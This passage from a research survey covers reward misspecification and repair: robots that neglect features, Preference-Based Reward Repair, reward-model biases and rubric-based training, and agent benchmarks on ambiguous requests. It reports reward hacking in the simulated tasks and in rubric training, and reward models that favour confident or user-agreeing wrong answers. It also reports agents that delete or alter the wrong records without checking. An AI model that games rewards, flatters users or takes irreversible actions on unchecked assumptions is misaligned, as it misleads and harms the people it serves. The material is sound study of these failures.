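The robot now gives distance from the laptop more than three times as much weight as keeping the cup level, although the owner considers them equally important. It may tilt the cup to get slightly farther from the laptop. None of the owner's answers can correct this, because the robot has assumed that they contain no information about the cup.

With two neglected features, explanations made little difference to the scores. A robot that gave explanations without correcting its starting belief did worse than the standard method, partly because answers about the laptop never corrected accidental weights on irrelevant objects. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the doubtful feature becomes clearer, but leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions halfway would confuse people.

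Explanations did better in a user study. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated trajectories and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was the laptop in one task and the person in the other. Each participant tried all four combinations, with and without a corrected belief and with and without an explanation. After ten questions, the correction and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about equally on its own, and using both worked best.

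The results with real people probably differ from the simulations because of how people answer without guidance. The simulated person weighed all four features correctly in every comparison, so an explanation could only narrow that judgement. Real people may lose track of some features even when they only have to choose between two videos.

Survey research supports this explanation. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, analysed how 1,432 Australians chose between pairs of health states, each described by five attributes. When all five attributes differed, an estimated 22% to 28% of people considered every one, depending on how the researchers constructed the pairs. When two of the five were the same in both options, the estimates rose to between 28% and 54%. A robot could likewise make its questions easier by showing trajectories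 that differ in only a few ways.

In the robot study, explanations made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants didn't significantly prefer them. One said they weren't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. These comments resemble the problem in the simulations, since the robot asked participants to set aside the balance between features, which it also needed to learn.

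Comparisons were physically much easier than demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study, where people moved the arm by hand. Overall workload was not significantly lower, and the two studies involved different people.

A robot can ask only about trajectories it can produce. In a kitchen example, a robot arm carried a knife near a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife closer to it after ten comparisons, while the corrected method kept the knife away. When the neglected feature was whether the knife pointed at the cat, all the methods did about equally well, because the available trajectories varied widely in where the knife pointed. Trajectories that avoided both the cat and the stove were less common, so the robot had fewer ways to ask how to balance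 the two. The stove feature was also imprecise because it measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, and the arm could pass close to the edge.

### Neglected emphasis and forgotten goals

In both user studies, the researchers told participants the four objectives in advance and repeated them before each condition: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. This let the researchers score the results against a known reward and isolate the effect of directing attention. But participants didn't have to realise for themselves that the laptop mattered, so the studies tested goals that people knew about but neglected to emphasise, rather than goals they had forgotten.

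An explanation might also remind owners of goals they forgot. An owner who hears that the robot is uncertain about the laptop may think of it for the first time, much as a designer might when a robot shows her a new environment. Testing this would require people who haven't heard the list of objectives, and another way to find out what they want. Explanations would still help only with features the robot already represents, since it can't measure the variance of a feature it lacks.

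The studies also didn't test whether the robot could identify the neglected feature. In the demonstration study, the robot always named the right one. In the comparison study, participants gave no demonstrations. Instead, a simulated demonstrator neglected one feature completely, and the robot knew which one. The variance test has therefore worked on simulated people who either attended to a feature or ignored it, but real attention can come and go within a single movement. These experiments don't show how often the test would find what a real person had neglected.

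### Asking people for their reasons

A robot can ask the person which feature mattered instead of naming one itself. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two trajectories of a simulated car and then say which feature was most responsible for their choice. People could also answer that they didn't know. The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by how much the feature differs between the two trajectories.

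In a pilot study, people compared trajectories more accurately when they also had to name a feature. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, this raises the chance of choosing the better one from 69% to 94%. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the program had also chosen pairs that differed in fewer features, which would make them easier to compare.

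In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also drew conclusions from what people left out. If someone explains a choice by one feature, the program infers that the other features didn't matter to that choice. It can then change the values of those features and keep the same answer.

For example, suppose two mushrooms have the feature values (0, 1) and (10, 2), where the first number is the amount of poison. A person prefers the first mushroom and mentions only the poison. The program swaps the second values to make a new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), and again treats the mushroom without poison as the person's choice. If there are six features and the person mentions two, the other four can be swapped in up to 15 ways, each of which gives another training example.

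The program also asked people which mushroom was better on each feature separately, and gave these answers the same weight in training as the overall choices. In tests with simulated and real answers, the program learned accurate rewards from fewer examples when it used both kinds of answers than when it used overall choices alone. Using both helped most when only a few features mattered. The method also worked on a flight-booking task, where people had described their preferences in ordinary language and GPT-4 identified the relevant features.

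In the user study, 36 people judged mushrooms according to reward functions that the researchers gave them, so they too knew the objective in advance. People who compared the mushrooms on every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who chose and also described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

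Assuming that people don't care about features they don't mention is reasonable when they know exactly what matters, but it is risky with the coffee owner, who watches only the cup. Suppose the owner prefers a path that keeps the cup level and stays 40 centimetres from the laptop to one that tips the cup and passes 5 centimetres away, and explains that the cup stayed level. The program then adds a pair with the two laptop distances swapped and again treats the level path as preferred. From the two pairs, the robot learns that the laptop is unimportant, although the owner may not have looked at it. Peng and colleagues limit this error somewhat by swapping the values only in that comparison, instead of assuming that the feature never matters.

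*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also asks people for reasons, to keep a program from crediting features that only happen to accompany the preferred behaviour. A stated reason can protect against such coincidences without any assumption about the features a person leaves out. A person's silence about a feature would be stronger evidence that it doesn't matter to them if the robot had already drawn attention to it. An owner who has just heard that the robot is uncertain about the laptop, and who still explains the choice by the cup alone, is less likely to have overlooked the laptop.

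## Repairing a written reward with comparisons

The comparisons in the coffee scene adjusted the weights of features that the arm already had. Comparisons can also teach an agent a reward function without a list of features, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learns to assign each step a reward so that the preferred trajectory tends to have the higher total. The agent trains on this learned reward, people compare its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

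Learning a reward from scratch ignores whatever the designer already got right. The traffic reward from the earlier test tasks was wrong about the on-ramp, but right that fast-moving traffic is usually good. A program can instead keep the written reward r̂ and learn only the correction g in r = r̂ + g. If the written reward is wrong in just a few situations, g is close to zero everywhere else and should take fewer comparisons to learn.

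### Adding a correction

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues used this idea to train robots. Their network takes the state, the action and the value of the written reward, and outputs a correction between −1 and 1 for each step. They train it on comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the written reward and the correction. The written reward can come from an engineer, a language model or an earlier round of learning from demonstrations.

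In two simulated tasks, opening a lock and pressing a button, robots trained on the written reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the correction, they reached 100%. The method also worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward, because the network learned that low written rewards went with preferred behaviour.

The written reward also made learning less sensitive to wrong answers. In the button task, when 10% of the answers were wrong, a robot that learned its reward from scratch succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 99% for one that corrected an engineer's reward. When 15% were wrong, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

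A program that knew the true reward gave most of the answers in these experiments. In one small test, five volunteers answered up to 400 comparisons instead, and the robot learned to open a window faster than it did from scratch. But the written reward only encouraged the robot to move its hand to the window, so the volunteers had to supply the goal of opening it, which nobody watching would overlook. Their screen also showed each clip's cumulative reward as a guide. The test is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a subtle omission.

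### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Cao and colleagues compare the agent's trajectories with one another, which works if some of them are reasonably good. If the agent is already exploiting the written reward, they may all be bad in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen in the tomato world. The agent passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. Runs that watered more of those three won every comparison, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the map. The agent kept going there and never explored the rest.

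Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, first posted in October 2025, brings in a second policy for contrast. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is the written reward.
2. Run the trained policy and a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations, several times each.
3. Ask which run is better, for every pairing of a run by the trained policy with a run by the reference policy.
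4. Fit a new g to all the comparisons so far, add it to the original written reward, and return to step 1.

The reference policy doesn't have to perform well. In the tomato world, it waters only three tomatoes, but a person who compares it with an agent standing at the sprinkler can see that only the reference policy is doing the task.

### The three terms of the loss

In step 4, a network learns a correction for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. Let g(ξ) be the sum of the corrections along a trajectory ξ. Training looks for the g that makes this loss as small as possible:

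L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the standard loss for comparisons. It adds up −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability that the corrected reward gives to the person's choice under the Bradley-Terry formula.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original written reward ranked as the person did. It averages g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)² over those pairs, which discourages changes to either trajectory.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the written reward ranked differently from the person. It averages g(ξ)² for the preferred trajectory only, so the other one is free to change.

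Suppose the person prefers a trajectory with a proxy return of 5 to one with a proxy return of 8. The written reward gives the person's choice a probability of only

1 / (1 + exp(8 − 5)) ≈ 0.05.

A correction of −5 on the second trajectory lowers its return to 3 and raises the probability to about 0.88. A correction of +5 on the first trajectory would raise the probability by the same amount, because only the difference between the returns matters. L_pref is therefore the same for both corrections, but L⁻ differs. The table uses this single pair, with λ₂ = 0.1.

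| Correction | Preferred trajectory | Other trajectory | Probability of the person's choice | L_pref | λ₂L⁻ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 |
| −5 on the other trajectory | 5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| +5 on the preferred trajectory | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 2.63 |

Lowering the bad trajectory's reward gives a much smaller total loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the loss this way because most known cases of reward hacking involve a written reward that is too high for some bad behaviour.

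The choice also affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the preferred trajectory came from the reference policy, and a third, unseen trajectory is better than both and has a proxy return of 7. Lowering the bad trajectory's return from 8 to 3 leaves the third with the highest return, so the agent tries it in the next round. If the reference trajectory's return is raised from 5 to 10 instead, the agent copies the reference policy and doesn't discover the third trajectory.

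The same preference for small changes can keep the agent from finding a better trajectory. Suppose a fourth trajectory is better than the third but has a proxy return of only 6. The agent tries the third, and the person prefers it to the reference trajectory. The written reward already ranked those two correctly (7 against 5), so the loss leaves the reward unchanged, and the agent does not try the fourth.

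The program reduces λ₁ and λ₂ as it collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. This keeps it from relying too heavily on the assumption that the written reward is too generous.

### Results in four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the pandemic, insulin, traffic and tomato tasks, whose written rewards all lead to reward hacking. They compared it with five alternatives:

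- training on the written reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and no comparisons
- learning a reward from scratch, using the pairs about which several networks disagree most
- learning a reward from scratch with the same penalty for departing from the reference policy
- residual reward modelling, the method of Cao and colleagues, with a different algorithm for training the policy
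- residual reward modelling with the penalty

The table summarises the repair method's results. The first results are averages over three runs. The researchers later ran their own method and the four methods that use comparisons again, bringing the total to nine runs each.

| Task | Comparisons per round | After two corrections | Significantly better than every repeated alternative in at least one round | Longer training on the repaired reward |
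|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Ahead of all five | Yes | Improves the policy |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Ahead of all five | Yes | Eventually makes the policy worse |
| Traffic | 361 | Level with learning from scratch | No | Does no harm |
| Tomatoes | 361 | Ahead of all five | Yes | Not reported |

No alternative significantly outperformed the repair method in any of the four tasks once comparisons had begun, and the repaired policies did better than the reference policy in all four. Given enough comparisons, the other methods sometimes caught up, but their performance often rose and fell from round to round, so a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

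In the tomato world, learning a reward from scratch went wrong even with 1,800 comparisons. Runs that visited more tomatoes had consistently won these comparisons, so the network learned to reward every step onto a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each one. The agent therefore stayed on a single tomato, much like the Atari agent that stayed on the top rung of its ladder.

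In traffic control, the repair method tied with learning from scratch, probably because the correction is easy to learn. Traffic control was also the only task where residual reward modelling could match the repair method's efficiency by using the same three-term loss alone. In the other tasks, residual reward modelling also needed the comparisons with the reference policy.

Using L_pref as the only loss term also made performance lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato world, the agent learned to value the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters and ignored the others, as one would expect if L_pref raises the reward of the preferred trajectory. Removing just one of the other two terms, L⁺ or L⁻, hurt performance only in the pandemic task, where L⁺ mattered more, and the insulin task, where L⁻ mattered more.

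The method was less sensitive to the quality of the reference policy. An untrained network did about as well in that role as an imitation of human behaviour. But the written reward has to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato world, the method didn't recover good behaviour.

A repaired reward can stop working well when agents train on it for longer than they did during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards past that number of steps, and in the insulin task the policy was nearly optimal at first and then got worse. The repaired reward is still a proxy, and the comparisons had only corrected the errors that agents found within the original training time. The researchers suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits the decline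 but also restricts what a designer can do with the reward afterwards.

### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here measures how far the policies tried in each round fall short of the best possible policy. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is about ten times larger, so the bound on average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

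The bound assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It also requires that, when comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, the program instead compare the two plausible policies it is most uncertain about.

The version tested on the four tasks never makes this switch, because finding those two policies is infeasible with neural networks and complex rewards. The bound therefore does not apply to it. The researchers tested the version with the switch in three random worlds of six states each, where regret grew more slowly than √T.

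A second theorem, for the version without the switch, shows that if the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This is a modest guarantee when the reference policy waters three tomatoes, and the agent can still get stuck as in the example above. The theorem also assumes error-free answers, but the simulated people in the experiments sometimes made mistakes.

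### A simulated person who overlooks nothing

In all four tasks, a program with access to the true reward stood in for a person and answered the comparisons. The pandemic reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, but the program took that damage into account in every answer. The experiments show that comparisons can repair a written reward if the answers reflect the missing detail, but they didn't test whether people would notice that detail.

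Noticing it would be hard work, because a person would have to judge 6,241 pairs of runs in each round of the pandemic task. Each run lasts 192 steps, and each step is described by 312 numbers. The method needs fewer comparisons than competing methods, but that is still a lot for anyone to judge carefully.

In the tomato world, the researchers doubled the noise in the simulated person's answers, and performance fell. With this much noise, the simulated person was right only 75% of the time about a pair it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time. However, random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, unlike the errors that come from consistently overlooking a detail.

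The second term of the loss could even make an oversight worse. Suppose the coffee owner compares the arm's short path over the laptop with a reference path around it, and watches only the cup. The cup stays level on both paths, so the owner picks the faster one. The written reward ranks the paths the same way, so L⁺ keeps the correction near zero for both. The owner's inattention is then treated as confirmation that the laptop could be left out of the reward.

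### What raters reward instead

Companies that train language models collect many comparisons, so there is more evidence about how real raters judge text. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the companies then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters can respond to surface qualities that usually accompany a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how well people could recognise the better of two outputs. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the worse output to reverse which of the two was longer, then had raters judge again. They estimate that about 66% of the raters' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. In a hypothetical case where raters picked the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30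 percentage points above chance would be associated with length.

Reward models show similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, four of them near the top of a public ranking. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a model preferred a wrong answer for the wrong reason.

When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. These reward models penalise honesty about doubt, a detail that most people would want in an assistant. A language model trained on such a reward has an incentive to sound certain whether or not it is.

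The reward models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. The researchers took questions that a model could judge correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then ranked the answer that agreed with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The reward models differed in how they responded to length. The researchers compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 words and padded correct answers of about 480. The oldest reward model favoured the padded ones. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had curated to remove a bias towards long answers, had the opposite fault and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

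Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They compared the network's internal activity on long and short answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the network calculated its score. This helped with length, hedging and the order of options. It didn't work for agreement, because removing the tendency to agree with wrong users also removed agreement with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias can redirect training towards other biases.

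These tests measure only the reward models, and a bias in them might come from the raters, from other language models that helped produce the training data, or from the training itself. Wang and colleagues argue that, whatever the source, surface qualities such as length, formatting and an authoritative tone survive the compression into a single number because they are easier to detect than truth.

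### Scoring rubrics

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is the weighted sum w·φ with features that are either 0 or 1. Because people can read the criteria, an omission seems easier to spot in a rubric than in a neural network.

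In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more capable models check the results.

The weak judge often credited criteria that the answers did not meet. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Across all runs, about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer contained only one.

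The strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The checkers preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

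The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for checking that the content was true or that something undesirable was absent. Rubric writers appear to face the same difficulty as Alice with her vase, because they can list what an answer should include but not every way it could become misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. Their checkers were also language models, which may miss the same problems as the judges.

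*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric for answers about a feverish baby has six criteria worth one point each: one for recommending urgent care, three for related guidance, and two for general tips. An answer that gives the urgent advice and the related guidance but no tips scores 4 out of 6, while one that omits only the urgent advice scores 5.

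The paper fixes this by grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the urgent advice and the related guidance form one group and the tips another, the first answer still scores 4 but the second scores 2. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

In the paper's main experiment, training a small model on summed medical rubrics raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

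The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, with rewritten groups and failure clauses, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and slightly improved the rubric score. The paper notes that the untrained model's cautious answers meet few of the rubric's other requirements, but the gap is large enough that missing criteria may be part of the problem.

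Other methods try to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never optimises quite the same rubric twice, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

Comparisons might also help repair rubrics. When judges compare a trained model's answers with the original model's without using a rubric, they produce the kind of evidence that Preference-Based Reward Repair uses. The original model serves as the reference policy. A correction learned from those comparisons could lower the score of padded answers without anyone writing a criterion against them. But the correction would also reflect the judges' tastes. If human raters favour length as strongly as *JudgmentBench* estimates, it could end up rewarding padding.

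## Details given in words and details left unsaid

The owner of the coffee could also tell the arm to keep away from the laptop, but they have to think of saying so, and a program has to turn the sentence into behaviour.

### Turning an instruction into a reward

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that already has a reward for completing its task and a user who describes how the agent should do it. In one simulation, a household agent must carry apples and eggs from a dining table to a sink. The user wants it to stay away from a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg, and to alternate between the two foods.

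An ordinary reward function can't express the second wish. Suppose the sink holds one apple and one egg. The state is the same whichever arrived last, so the function must give fetching an egg next the same score in both cases, although the user wants an egg in only one of them.

The agent therefore decides at two levels. The upper level picks a subtask, such as fetching an egg, and the lower level picks the movements that carry it out. Each level has its own reward:

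upper level: r_task(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)
lower level: r_sub(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a)

Here s is the state, a the action, o the current subtask and o⁻ the previous one. r_task is the task reward that the agent can expect by the end of the subtask, and r_sub rewards progress within the subtask. A language model writes the other two terms, r̃_H and r̃_L, from the user's words. For the apples and eggs, r̃_H could add points when o and o⁻ involve different foods, and r̃_L could subtract points for being near the stool while o involves an egg.

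The prompt for the language model, GPT-4o in the tests, contains a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code, the lists of subtasks and actions, and the user's wishes. It also includes the rough size of the task reward, because a preference term that is too small has no effect and one that is too large can outweigh the task reward. The model writes eight candidates for each term. The program discards code that doesn't run or that refers to variables the simulator lacks, trains agents on the rest, and keeps the agents that still complete the task.

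Qian and colleagues compared this with asking the same language model for a single ordinary reward function. The table shows the share of agents that reached the highest possible combined score for the task and the preferences, counting only agents that completed the task.

| Simulation | What the user asks for | Two-level reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type of supply before starting another; avoid hazards while carrying | 69.2% | 12.5% |
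| Apples and eggs | Alternate the foods; avoid the stool when handling eggs | 62.5% | 0% |
| Making a salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 92.9% | 10.0% |

The ordinary rewards failed in different ways across tasks. In the rescue task, some of the code used the agent's position to guess what it had last delivered. In the kitchen with the stool, the code applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent walked past the stool on the way. On average, it avoided the stool less well than an agent whose reward had no preference term.

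An ordinary reward function could express the alternation if the description of the state included the previous subtask, so the theoretical advantage of two levels depends partly on how the state is described. Using two levels does seem to help a language model write correct code. In the salad task, an ordinary reward could express the chopping order, but only one candidate did. Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and salad agents also preferred the two-level versions, rating them 4.47 out of 5 for chopping order, compared with 1.70 for the ordinary versions.

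The researchers made the job easier by supplying the subtasks and sorting the user's wishes into the two levels in advance. Even so, more than a third of the agents in the apples-and-eggs task fell short. A newer language model might do better with either kind of reward. But the method adds only what the user mentions, so if the user forgets to mention the stool, the reward will include no penalty for it.

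### When the request is the whole specification

People now ask language-model agents to book travel, edit files and change settings. Users don't write a reward function, so the request has to serve as the specification. If the request leaves out a detail, the agent can guess, look for the answer in its surroundings, or ask the user.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested how well agents do without asking. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone and fall into four categories:

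- Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios): someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
- Catastrophic risk (56): a request to delete old documents doesn't cover active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy and security (46): before forwarding a project's emails to a new supplier, the agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
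- Accessibility (33): a user with poor eyesight who wants help with video calls probably also needs larger text and higher contrast.

Each scenario has hidden rules that the agent must discover by trying things and reading settings. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two people can each wear one earbud for a podcast. After connecting them, the agent must switch the audio to mono, because in stereo each person would hear only one channel. It must also centre the phone's balance setting, which sends most of the sound to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to press play again. One language model simulates the phone, and another checks the result against a list of criteria.

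GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 met every criterion in 39.5% of scenarios, and the best model with downloadable weights did so in 27.3%.

These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. A program repeatedly revised the scenarios to make a model fail, adding timing constraints or extra steps. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one of the leading models scored 70% or less and at least one met every criterion. This excluded requests that every model handled well. The filter guarantees that each scenario is solvable, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret because the researchers chose scenarios on which some of the ranked models had done poorly. Newer models have since replaced all 16 ranked models.

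The reasons agents failed may stay relevant after their scores are out of date. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted on what they saw first and never checked the calendar or the accessibility settings. Others switched on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or didn't check whether a change should be temporary.

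### Rules that leave no trace

A different kind of test starts with a complete request and makes part of it ambiguous or removes it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 office and computing tasks, such as compiling a sales report or setting file permissions. Each task has six variants, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage the information it receives. The 20,160 runs included no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models.

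The researchers always scored the agent against the complete request. Success means finishing the task and respecting its restrictions.

| Request | Finished the task | Respected the restrictions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
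| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal mostly kept agents from finishing. Some paused to ask a question, and those runs counted as unfinished because nobody replied. When the context was unclear, agents processed about 67,000 more tokens (pieces of text) per run than with a complete request, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with a complete request but never succeeded.

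The agents had little chance of avoiding that zero. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that the profiles expose private information and aren't needed. The version without constraints drops both the ban and the warnings, then tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A conscientious human assistant would probably open the profiles too. The result shows that agents can't guess a rule when every mention of it has been removed and the request nudges them towards breaking it.

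Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking would have helped. For every run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the outcome with the average outcome of the same model and harness on the complete request. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. Since no run had succeeded without the constraints, and agents succeed 76.5% of the time with a complete request, a gain of 3.2 points suggests that they asked in only about 4% of those runs. An agent gets stuck without a goal and notices that something is missing, but it works smoothly without a restriction, as the coffee arm does when its designer tests it on a clear table.

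The harness also affected how often agents asked. On incomplete requests, agents in NullClaw asked in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

### What a search lets the agent see

An agent needn't ask the user a question it can settle by looking. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for irreversible and other consequential actions. Every request rests on assumptions; for example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits. Before acting, the agent should have seen that the assumption is true or had the user settle the doubt. Otherwise, it may act only if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

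They wrote 16 requests of this kind and varied what the agent's search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
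| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two; the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the newest models saw a count of two, they always opened the second reservation and then stopped. Most earlier agents stopped only after seeing both reservations.

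No agent could do well in the second row. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one reservation or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases before asking its first question. Similarly, a robot learns nothing from an intact vase if Alice never walked near it. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions doesn't help either, because the agent then holds back just as often when there is only one reservation.

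A user's request can contain a claim for the agent to check. In a second set of tasks, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, while the search result shows that it contains one item. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true went ahead with deletion and similar actions 28% of the time, on average, when it was false, compared with 67% on the same evidence without the claim. But among 18 agents that reliably acted on a single record, adding "There is only one" to the reservation requests raised the rate of acting despite a count of two from 65% to 78%. These agents seem to check what a user says about the record they are looking at and trust what the user says about anything else.

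Even the newest models make serious mistakes when a tool doesn't show them the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing test of customer-service agents. The search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. The researchers then changed the tool to ask for a street address before returning any account. This ruled out the mistake when the user was truthful and knew the address. Agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

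### Preferences the user has not formed yet

Asking the user works only if the user has an answer. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with four kinds of preference. A language model plays the user and reveals each kind under different conditions. The scores below, out of 1, are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, and cover only the runs it completed.

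| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | A shoe size that the user gives only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | A protein powder that is ideally non-GMO | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | A colour that is out of stock, so the user must accept another | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by information | Carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe, which the user first hears of from the agent | 0.23 | 0.65 |

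Flexible preferences score well partly because the agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. Each of the five models satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. That is a hard test for travel scenarios, which have 11 preferences on average. An agent that satisfied each preference 87% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 11 in only 22% of scenarios. All five models are now out of date.

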